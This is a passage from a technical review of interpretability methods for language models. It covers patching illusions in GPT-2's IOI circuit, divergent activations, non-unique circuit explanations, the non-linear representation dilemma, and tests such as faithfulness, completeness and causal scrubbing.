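The circuit tracers' methods don't reveal the mistake. Path patching changes the input from 1 to 5 but passes the change only to the sum, and the output rises to 5. Blocking changes the input to 5 but holds the sum at 1. The units become 3, −2 and 5, so the output stays at 1. Both results suggest that the sum carries the input's whole effect, but h₃ passes the same two tests. Effects in this network add together, so two separate parts can each carry the whole effect only if a third part, here the difference h₁ − h₂, cancels one of them.

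### A learned direction in the IOI circuit

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream corresponds to h₃ when it carries a signal past an MLP, and the MLP's neurons correspond to h₁ and h₂. For example, the S-inhibition heads' signal passes the layer 8 MLP on its way to the name movers. This MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations at each token to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity, three quarters of the total, have no effect on what the MLP adds to the stream.

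Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction in these neurons at the last token. Patching it was supposed to make the model behave as if "Mary and John went to the store" had begun "John and Mary". They used the same method to find another direction in the residual stream just after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference. A fall of 100% would remove the model's preference for the right name, and a larger fall would reverse it.

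| Part patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, learned direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

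The MLP direction failed two tests. Most of its effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part that the output matrix maps to zero, and patching the whole MLP slightly raised the logit difference. The MLP's output also barely differed between the two name orders before the patch but differed strongly afterwards.

The residual direction kept most of its effect after the researchers removed the part that later components don't read. Together, later components read every dimension of the stream, so for this test the researchers counted as unread whatever the name movers' queries ignore. The residual direction was also close to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads write to the residual direction.

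Makelov and colleagues expect most unused MLPs between two communicating components to contain misleading directions. The neurons take the residual stream as input, so some combination of their activations varies with the signal, and the output matrix can write in almost any direction. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which is good evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the MLP learned.

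### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard these directions as an ordinary part of how networks represent information.

Their main argument is that h₃, the good direction in the toy network, fails the test of removing the part that doesn't affect the output. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1). The part of h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), that lies along (0, 2, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect.

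The figure depends on not rescaling the vector to length 1. By the same calculation, the sum of h₁ and h₂ keeps two fifths of its effect, so the supposedly illusory direction does better than the good one. After rescaling, both directions keep their full effect, because both point along (0, 2, 1). Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make h₃ look worse, but their objection to the test stands, because it can't identify the good direction in this network with or without rescaling. The test is more informative about the layer 8 MLP, whose output matrix uses up to 768 dimensions instead of one.

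Wu and colleagues also point out that the toy network has more than one valid description. Rotating the hidden units gives an equivalent network in which the sum of h₁ and h₂ plays the role of h₃. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. They add that there are good reasons to treat components as separate, since heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work.

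Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% IOI result as a failure to find any structure. They also criticise the percentage measure, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of nearly 50% matters because several components often share a signal, and three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

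The two groups agree more than they appear to. When Wu and colleagues ran their own search, the learned direction produced the predicted answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% of the time in the MLP. The groups still disagree about what it means if a direction has an effect that its component as a whole lacks. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many MLPs contain meaningful signals that happen to cancel out. Neither position supports the claim that the S-inhibition heads normally steer the name movers through the layer 8 MLP.

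### Activations that no input produces

Patching the sum sets h₂ to 2, a value it has on no input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls activations outside the natural range divergent and shows that they are common. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Enough patches of individual coordinates will eventually produce a point outside the natural region, unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. In trained models, Grant, Han and colleagues found divergent activations when they used DAS, sparse autoencoders (which rebuild an activation from learned features), and patches that add the average difference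 between two classes.

Divergence is harmless if later computation does not use it. It can also be harmless if a later layer uses only the sign of a value and the patch changes only its size. Grant and colleagues stress that whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change that never reaches the output can still mislead a researcher about an intermediate layer.

Harmful divergence activates a route that ordinary inputs leave inactive. In one worked example, a network outputs "class A" if any of three units is on. The third unit is on when h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is above 0, which is never true of the natural examples. The researcher takes two examples of class B and adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each. Both now produce the expected output, "class A", but only one does so through a normal mechanism, the first unit, which real members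 of class A also use. The other starts at (0, 0, 1, 0) and becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which turns on only the third unit.

A patch that looks safe on the tested prompts may also cause abnormal behavior on others. In an extended version of the example, the patched network switches to a third class once a context value exceeds 0.75, while on ordinary inputs the network switches only above 1.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to DAS's training that pulls patched activations towards natural ones with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. They note that a hidden route may still be active after divergence is reduced, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

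A strict ban on unnatural activations would also exclude good interventions. In the toy network, patching h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no real input produces because h₁ and h₃ are equal on every real input.

### Learned directions that exceed the whole state

Patching Makelov and colleagues' residual direction had a larger effect than patching the whole stream that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when the changes are small, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

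Suppose the input changes a state by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit of either coordinate. Patching the whole state raises the output by 1. Patching only along a direction 22.5° from the first axis raises it by 1.21, because the patch also moves the second coordinate by 0.35, which the input never changes. Patching only along the perpendicular direction moves the second coordinate by −0.35 and lowers the output by 0.21.

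Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started with the last state before the output, a bottleneck where patching the whole state has the same effect as replacing the input. They call this effect T. They trained DAS from the same starting directions with different objectives:

- The usual objective, cross-entropy, rewards a higher probability for the desired answer. The learned direction exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, with a median effect between 1.64T and 3.00T depending on the model.
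- A second objective penalised any difference from T. The learned effect was then typically within about 3% of T.

Only the objective changed, so most of the excess came from it rather than from how the network normally works. This matters when comparing methods by effect size, as the CausalGym benchmark does. DAS's published scores on CausalGym are typically two to three times those of whole-state patching.

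Tanyel and Ayvaz also mapped effects inside the six smallest models, which have up to 1 billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the change in input could reach. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04T, but one in ten was above 0.43T.

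In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B is prompted for a verdict on a film after the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 moved the verdict by 0.09T, while patching only the learned direction moved it by 0.86T. When the researchers held all later attention at its unpatched values, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09T, so it had worked mainly by changing where later heads attended.

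An excess does not prove that a direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues' residual direction had a larger effect than the whole stream but passed their other tests. But an excess does make the size of a learned direction's effect a poor measure of how much the network normally sends by that route. Evidence from inside larger models is limited, because Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on only three tasks.

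### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that edits can succeed even in layers where causal tracing does not locate the fact, so the common practice of checking a fact's location by editing the model there is misleading. They argue that a successful edit alone does not show that the location was necessary or the best one, or that edits work better where tracing scores are higher.

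Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced along with causal tracing, changes an MLP's output matrix from W to W + abᵀ. For neuron activations x, the edited MLP adds an extra term to its output:

extra output = (b · x) a

The vector b determines which inputs trigger the edit, and a determines what the edit writes. Since b can respond to differences between neurons that W ignored, the edit can make the MLP pass on information that it never passed on before. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, intervening along one direction closely approximated ROME's edits. Without the part of that direction that W ignores, the intervention scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means full confidence in the new fact.

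An edit is supposed to change the model, so ROME can legitimately use a new route, but it is a mistake to infer that the fact was stored there. Wu and colleagues criticise a related experiment in which Makelov and colleagues learned a separate patching direction for each pair of facts. Such a direction may only insert the second fact's answer and would probably not work for other facts. Wu and colleagues' objection weakens the evidence from those patches, but not Hase and colleagues' finding. The results on LLaDA and Dream described earlier suggest that researchers have to check the relationship in each model.

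### Removing a conflict instead of resolving it

A patch can also affect the answer for a real reason but mislead researchers about what the patched head does. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and asked them to infer that "?" means addition. One example, such as "7 ? 2 = 5", followed a different rule. Across their tasks and models, a single bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average. They propose that early and middle heads take in the conflict and that late heads fail to resolve it.

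Jiao and colleagues argue that activation patching would identify the wrong heads as resolvers. Replacing an early head's value with its value from a prompt without the bad example removes the conflict, so the later heads have nothing to resolve. The answer recovers, so the early head looks like a resolver.

They did not test this by patching, but a simple model shows the argument is sound. Let C be 1 if the network registers a conflict, and let R be 1 if it resolves conflicts correctly. The answer is right if C is 0 or R is 1. On a prompt where the network fails, C is 1 and R is 0. Setting C to 0 or setting R to 1 corrects the answer, so both patches get the same score. A researcher who patched C would be right that the answer depends on C, but wrong to conclude that C resolves conflicts.

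Jiao and colleagues instead looked for resolvers by measuring each head's direct contribution to the logits. This method has the opposite bias, because it gives a low score to any head that acts through later heads, whatever its role. Their finding that the failing resolvers are mostly in late layers may therefore be partly due to the method. Ablation doesn't separate the roles either, since removing heads from either group could improve accuracy by more than 10% in relative terms. Their best evidence for the proposed order comes from intervening upstream, where ablating the early heads weakened the late heads' shift towards the wrong rule more than ablating random heads did.

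### Checks for an upstream claim

If a researcher finds a direction in M that controls the answer and claims that an upstream component A acts through it, the first check is to patch M's whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting this result beside every learned effect. If patching the whole state at some place does nothing, they recommend not treating a learned effect there as evidence that the network uses that place. They also patch each place together with one other part of the same layer, in case the place matters only in combination.

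The whole-state comparison is uninformative at a bottleneck. In the toy network, patching all three units gives an output of 5, and so does patching the misleading sum. The comparison works if the researcher patches only h₁ and h₂, just as Makelov and colleagues patched only the MLP.

A second check is whether the patched activations resemble natural ones. Grant and colleagues recommend repeating the intervention in varied contexts and reporting any divergence that affects later layers. For a learned direction, it is most important to compare the values that later components read with those in ordinary runs. In the toy network, this comparison would show that h₂ is never 2 in ordinary runs.

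The researcher also needs evidence that A writes to the part of the direction that later components read. Showing that A changes the activation along the direction is not enough. In the toy network, the input changes the sum of h₁ and h₂, but only through h₁, which the output ignores.

The residual direction in the IOI circuit meets this requirement, since the S-inhibition heads write to it and the name movers read from it. Wu and colleagues' searches for name position at the last token also point to the attention heads in layer 8. Patches gave the predicted answer about 11% of the time in the stream entering the layer, 48% in the combined output of its heads, and 69% in the stream leaving it. Patches to any single head in the layer gave it 0% of the time. These searches therefore support a claim about the heads as a group, not about head 8.6 or 8.10 alone.

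## Whether the evidence picks out one explanation

The residual direction in the IOI circuit passed the tests in the last section, but a different explanation might have passed them too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for it, and one can similarly ask whether enough data would leave only one explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) uses zebra finches to illustrate the problem. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, which suggests that the region produces the song. But the same disruption would occur if suddenly silencing the region disturbed other circuits downstream, and this is probably what happens, because finches recover from permanent damage to the region.

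### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. One network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried both of the orders in which researchers usually work:

- Circuit first: they went through the possible circuits, kept those that gave the right answer on every input, and listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid readings each, more than 45,000 in total.
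- Algorithm first: they started from algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to test which neurons could stand for the variables. They found 159 minimal mappings that passed.

A circuit can have several readings because some combinations of values never occur. Suppose a network computes

a = x₁ + x₂

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and answers 1 if a − 2b is above 0. Call a neuron "on" if its value is above 0. One reading of the last step is "a and not b". Another is "exactly one of a and b is on". These readings differ only when b is on and a is off, which no input produces. A researcher can create that state by patching a from the input (0, 0) and b from the input (1, 1). Then a − 2b is −2, and the network answers 0, as only the first reading predicts.

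A third reading swaps the names of b's values, so that b is "on" unless both inputs are 1, and describes the last step as "a and b". No experiment can distinguish it from the first reading, because both make the same claim in different words. A count of valid explanations can therefore include some that make different claims and some that differ only in wording.

Méloux and colleagues accept that researchers may not need a unique explanation if the ones they have let them predict and control the network. This is less reassuring for upstream claims, because two explanations that are identical downstream can lead researchers to edit different upstream components.

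The problem also occurs outside toy networks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in a network trained on handwritten digits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that several circuits in Llama-2 7B write the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families and found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Zero ablation and resampling also gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so the choice of ablation can determine which explanation the evidence supports.

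*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) distinguishes mere non-uniqueness, where two different circuits both preserve the model's performance, from strong non-uniqueness, where the two circuits also share few connections. Circuits that differ by one unimportant connection usually support the same claims about upstream causes, but circuits that share few connections may not.

A large ablation effect doesn't identify one circuit either. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit, because the circuits shared most of their components.

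### When any algorithm fits any network

Causal abstraction seems to offer a stricter test, because the explanation has to predict many interventions. How strict it is depends on which alignments it allows. Take a network with two 0/1 inputs, p and q. Its hidden layer copies both, and its output copies p and ignores q. Now consider this algorithm:

- V is 1 if p and q are different.
- The answer is 1 if V and q are different.

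The algorithm always gives the right answer, p, but the network never compares its inputs. The claim that it computes V upstream is false.

An alignment can nevertheless make the claim pass every interchange intervention. It recodes the hidden layer from (p, q) to (V, q), the intervention replaces the base's V with the source's, and the alignment translates the result back. For example, suppose the base is (1, 1) and the source is (1, 0). The base has V = 0 and q = 1, and the source has V = 1. The swap therefore gives V = 1 and q = 1, which translates back to p = 0 and q = 1. The network then outputs 0, and so does the algorithm, because V and q are now equal. Both original inputs gave 1, so the swap changed the output.

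The same happens for all 16 base-source pairs, and every patched activation is one the network produces on some input. The comparison takes place entirely inside the alignment.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is possible in general. If an alignment can recode each layer in any reversible way, then any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

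1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

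The second condition lets the alignment recover the whole input from a layer's activation. The alignment can then compute whatever value the algorithm's variable should have and store it in one recoded coordinate. The remaining coordinates keep the other information that later steps use.

After a swap, the recoded layer may hold a combination that no input produces. The alignment can translate that combination into any unused activation, so we can define it to use one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists.

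These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for randomly initialised transformers, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

The theorem shows only that a perfect alignment exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such alignments, starting with a hierarchical equality task. The IIA for the pairwise comparisons fell substantially in the third layer of a trained network when they used rotations, which are linear, but was close to perfect in every layer when they used a flexible non-linear alignment. A researcher using rotations would have concluded that the comparisons are available early and mostly used up later, but the non-linear results don't show where the comparisons are.

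On networks with random weights, the most flexible alignment still reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above 80%. The theorem does not cover this result, because these networks had not learned the task and so fail its fifth condition. However, an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object stayed near 50% IIA even in trained networks, probably because the alignment was still not flexible enough.

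The IOI results were more extreme. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues aligned the algorithm with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters and reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer alignment gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training. A high IIA with such an alignment is therefore no evidence that a model has learned to identify indirect objects, let alone that it does so through a particular upstream variable.

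### Restricting the alignment

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear alignments. In the network that copies p, no rotation that assigns one direction to V passes more than 10 of the 16 tests. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of linear alignments rose roughly as the model's accuracy did, as one would expect if the alignments reflected what the model had learned.

This restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store variables in linear subspaces. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against it as a universal rule, including language models that represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear search can miss a real cause. Linear alignments sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues use the term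 "non-linear representation dilemma" for the choice between missing real variables and fitting false ones.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a different reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare the theorem to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive definition, almost any physical system carries out any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm under any alignment that lets us control the network as the algorithm describes, but they deny that every such description is a good explanation, because a good one should also predict what happens on new inputs.

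Their example is a child who has learned hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. An alignment contrived to fit the original inputs gives no reason to expect this. They see predictive success on new inputs as a partial justification for linear alignments, but expect that some networks will need more complex ones.

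The IOI experiments support this reply. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear alignment on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. Testing on unseen sentences with familiar names would not have exposed this failure, because the learned alignments did generalise to those. But generalisation is not enough to show that an alignment is correct, since the one in the p and q network works on every possible input and still misdescribes what the network computes.

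For upstream claims, researchers can justify a further restriction without any theory of representation. If the claim is that head 3.0 holds the variable, the alignment may use only that head's output. The theorem's alignments can use everything in a layer, including information that bypasses the head. In the p and q network, a researcher who claims that the first hidden unit holds V can patch only that unit, and the claim then fails half of the tests.

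### Two variables that always agree

Naming the component doesn't pick out one explanation if two components have the same value on every input. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, describes a network with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, that are either both 0 or both 1. A later variable X₃ copies X₁, the output copies X₃, and X₂ has no effect on the output.

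Suppose someone proposes the chain "X₂ causes X₃, which causes the output". The chain gives the right output on both permitted inputs. It also does so when a researcher sets X₃ to 0 or 1, because the output depends on X₃. The explanation therefore meets the post's definition of a causal abstraction but names the wrong upstream cause.

The two inputs have to differ before any experiment can reveal the mistake. There are four ways in which X₃ could depend on X₁ and X₂ and still give the right value on the permitted inputs:

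| How X₃ depends on the inputs | X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0 | X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies X₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Copies X₂ | 0 | 1 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ or X₂ | 1 | 1 |

Two experiments tell all four apart. Either experiment alone leaves two possibilities.

One commenter on the post suggested keeping the explanation but adding the condition X₁ = X₂, since researchers often want to explain typical behaviour. The author replied that the condition would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good account of the mechanism. The author seems right if the claim is about which variable the network reads. Setting X₁ and X₂ to different values leaves the equation for X₃ unchanged, even if such inputs never occur, so the experiment reveals a dependence that already existed.

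In a large network, though, an unnatural combination may also activate pathways that are normally inactive. Researchers can reduce this risk by looking for unusual prompts that separate the two variables before resorting to patching.

Another commenter objected more generally that, for any explanation that fits a given set of inputs, one can construct a network that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on a new one. No finite set of experiments can rule out every such network, so researchers always need assumptions about which ones are plausible.

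### Whether papers state their assumptions

In *Position*, Lin and Liu examined whether ten interpretability papers, including the IOI study, state such assumptions. Economists who claim a causal effect are expected to explain what must be true for their data to support it. None of the ten papers had a section on these identifying assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness or ablation effect as support for a causal claim without saying what else the claim required, and three more did so with caveats. The two that clearly distinguished the measure from the causal claim were both critiques of existing methods.

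A second audit covered 30 papers. Again, none had a section dedicated to assumptions, and between 19 and 26 of them, depending on how the auditors settled disagreements, gave a success measure instead.

The second audit is weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title, and an abstract is unlikely to contain a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper had disclosed any assumptions (0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The first audit used the main texts, but it had one coder and a hand-picked sample. *Position* is also too harsh on the IOI study in saying that Wang and colleagues never engaged with parallel pathways, since they discovered the backup heads.

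Regardless of the counts, neither a patching effect nor a high IIA rules out other explanations that would predict the same changes. A patching effect shows what changed when a researcher intervened, and a high IIA shows that one explanation predicted those changes.

### Choosing an experiment on which rivals disagree

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. It starts with all the candidate explanations that fit the observations so far, then finds the intervention that requires the fewest resources among those for which any two candidates predict different results. After running that intervention, it discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong, and repeats until no intervention within the resource limit can separate those that remain. If the truth was among the original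 candidates, all the remaining candidates correctly predict the result of every intervention within that limit, even if they describe the mechanism differently.

They tested this on image classifiers with their own version of the coinciding-variables problem. Each image has three digits. The first determines whether the network must classify the left or the right digit, and the task is to detect whether that digit is 5 or more. In the observed images, digits of 5 or more are reddish and lower digits are greenish, so a network can use either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new ones. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answer 26% of the time, as often as those of a classifier that uses only colour.

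The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to determine how a network would respond to small edits. Its results were all correct when the true explanation was among the candidates.

In three networks, every candidate explanation wrongly assumed that a certain unit, which encodes the first digit, controls where the network looks. A separate encoder controls this, and setting the unit changed nothing. Toy network 2 has the same structure, with the suspected component A idle. The candidates agreed about what the unit did, which gave the procedure no reason to test it. With the widest range of interventions, 97% of runs that covered the unit ended with a false guarantee. Twenty randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these false guarantees. Researchers who test only where known explanations disagree can therefore miss an error that those explanations all share.

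It also helps to know when two explanations differ. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, renaming b's values in the XOR network gives an equivalent interpretation.

They estimate equivalence by altering components outside each model's circuit and comparing the internal representations of the resulting variants and the original models. Each variant should be a new implementation of the same interpretation. The score approaches 1 if a variant of the first model is no more similar to the first model than to the second. On the IOI task, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families but only 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. The test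 depends on researchers having found the right circuits, and it does not identify the step at which two interpretations differ.

### Rivals to an upstream claim

Suppose a researcher claims that A causes Y through M. The table lists four other explanations that can predict the same results as this claim for every intervention on M alone. For each, it gives an experiment that would distinguish that explanation from the claim.

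| Rival | Experiment |
|---|---|
| M reads B, which always has the same value as A | Give A and B different values |
| M reads both A and B | Change each alone, then both |
| A affects Y, but not through M | Change A while holding M fixed |
| A carries a different fact from the one claimed | Patch A from inputs where only one of the two facts changes |

In the IOI circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads always signal the repeated name together, so experiments further downstream cannot show which signal the network uses. In Wang and colleagues' path patching, heads from both groups affected the answer, so both contribute. It is also not exactly true that either signal alone is enough, because corrupting one would then have had no effect.

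The two remaining possibilities are that the S-inhibition heads need both signals and that the signals add up. Corrupting both groups along the same path would help to distinguish them. The damage should be little more than from corrupting one group completely if the heads need both signals, but close to the sum of the separate effects if the signals add up.

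## How circuit explanations are tested

Experiments like these test one link at a time, and a circuit of 26 heads has hundreds of possible links, so researchers also score the circuit as a whole. Most of these scores measure what the components do together, so a good score can be weak evidence about any one upstream component.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria that later circuit papers commonly use. They ran a circuit by itself by mean-ablating every head outside it, then measured the average logit difference. F(C) is this average for circuit C, and F(G) is the average for the whole network, which is 3.56.

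A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the network, meaning that |F(G) − F(C)| is small. For the IOI circuit the gap is 0.46, so its 26 heads alone achieve 87% of the network's performance.

A circuit is complete if it still matches the network when a researcher damages both in the same way. For every subset K of the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(G without K)|

should be small. Suppose a network runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one works. One sub-circuit alone is faithful. But if a researcher removes it from both the circuit and the network, the circuit has nothing left, while the network can still use the other sub-circuit.

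The IOI circuit has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. They then built subsets one head at a time, always adding the head that widened the gap most. This harder test gave a gap of 3.09, so by that measure the circuit is far from complete.

A circuit is minimal if every head v in it matters. For each v, there should be a subset K of the other heads for which

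|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The subset is necessary because removing one of several redundant heads may change nothing until the others are gone. With a suitable K for each head, removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

Only the minimality test examines upstream heads one at a time. It ablates each head with everything outside the circuit already disabled, so it shows that the head matters to the isolated circuit, but not how its effect travels or what information it carries.

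A faithfulness test can fail to detect that a circuit is missing upstream heads. Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backups, the negative name movers, two of the four induction heads and one duplicate-token head. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit. The completeness test with random subsets and whole classes of heads did show that the naive circuit was incomplete.

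### A wrong upstream part with a perfect score

Suppose a researcher claims that the input X sets A, A sets M, and M sets the output Y. The proposed circuit consists of A and M. X is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Ablating a component replaces its value with the one it has on the corrupted prompt. In three of the four networks below, the claim about A is wrong.

| Network | Equations | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Minimality score of A | Faithfulness gap when ablating connections |
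|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is right | M = A, Y = M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A is idle | M = X, Y = M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A has a twin, B | M = (A or B), Y = M | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A acts beside M | M = X, Y = (A and M) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful in all four cases. The minimality test shows that A is idle, and the completeness test reveals the twin. When A acts in parallel with M, the circuit passes all three tests even though A has no effect on M.

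It passes because ablating the components outside a circuit leaves intact every connection among its members and between them and the input. For the last column, the researcher instead keeps only the claimed connections and gives all the others their corrupted values. This test detects both networks in which M doesn't read A, but not the twin.

None of the four tests checks what A computes. A researcher could believe that A detects a repeated name when it records a position, and every number in the table would be the same.

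### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, tests what the components compute as well as which ones matter. The researcher writes the explanation as a simple graph of variables and states which part of the network stands for each variable. The method then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right:

1. Pick a reference input and start at the output.
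2. Consider each component that, according to the explanation, feeds the current one. Draw a new input on which that component's variable has the same value as on the reference input.
3. Draw one unrelated input at random, and use it for everything else that feeds the current component.
4. Move to each component from step 2, treat its new input as the reference, and repeat until reaching the network's input.
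5. Compute the output from all these mixed activations. Average the performance over many reference inputs and compare it with that of the untouched network.

Suppose the explanation is that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name, which they get from the duplicate-token and induction heads. A researcher can then take the S-inhibition heads' output from any sentence with the repeated name in the same place, the duplicate-token heads' output from another such sentence, and everything else the S-inhibition heads read from an unrelated one. These replacements should reduce the model's performance somewhat, because the S-inhibition heads also carry some information about the name itself.

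Scrubbing tests upstream claims more directly than faithfulness does because it replaces the inputs to M separately, depending on whether the explanation includes them as causes. In the toy networks, if X is 0 or 1 equally often, scrubbing exposes all three mistakes because the scrubbed output is correct 100% of the time when the claim is right, but only 75% when A has a twin and 50% (chance) in the other two cases.

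Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The explanation began with three heads that pass information directly to the output. Adding an account of where two of those heads get their information gave a score of 88%, on a scale where 100% is the original model's performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. Adding an account of the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both accounts gave 72%. The score fell as the upstream claims became more specific, which a test of the three heads as a set could not have shown. In a separate test on induction, the standard explanation recovered 35% of the performance, and a revised explanation with more routes recovered 86%.

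The method still has several weaknesses:

- It can't distinguish two variables that agree on the whole dataset.
- It needs other inputs with exactly the same value of a variable, and the dataset may contain none.
- It can overrate an incomplete explanation. If the explanation ignores heads that work against the right answer, as the negative name movers do, scrubbing randomises their output and may remove some of the harm they normally cause.
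- In the worst case, its cost grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

The score is also hard to interpret. One of the method's authors later admitted not knowing what scores such as 20% or 50% meant, since an explanation with such a score could be basically wrong or mostly right but missing minor details.

### Ablation choices and statistical tests in 2024

By 2024, researchers had published enough circuits to ask whether the scores themselves were reliable. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices behind every faithfulness score:

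- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- what values to substitute
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

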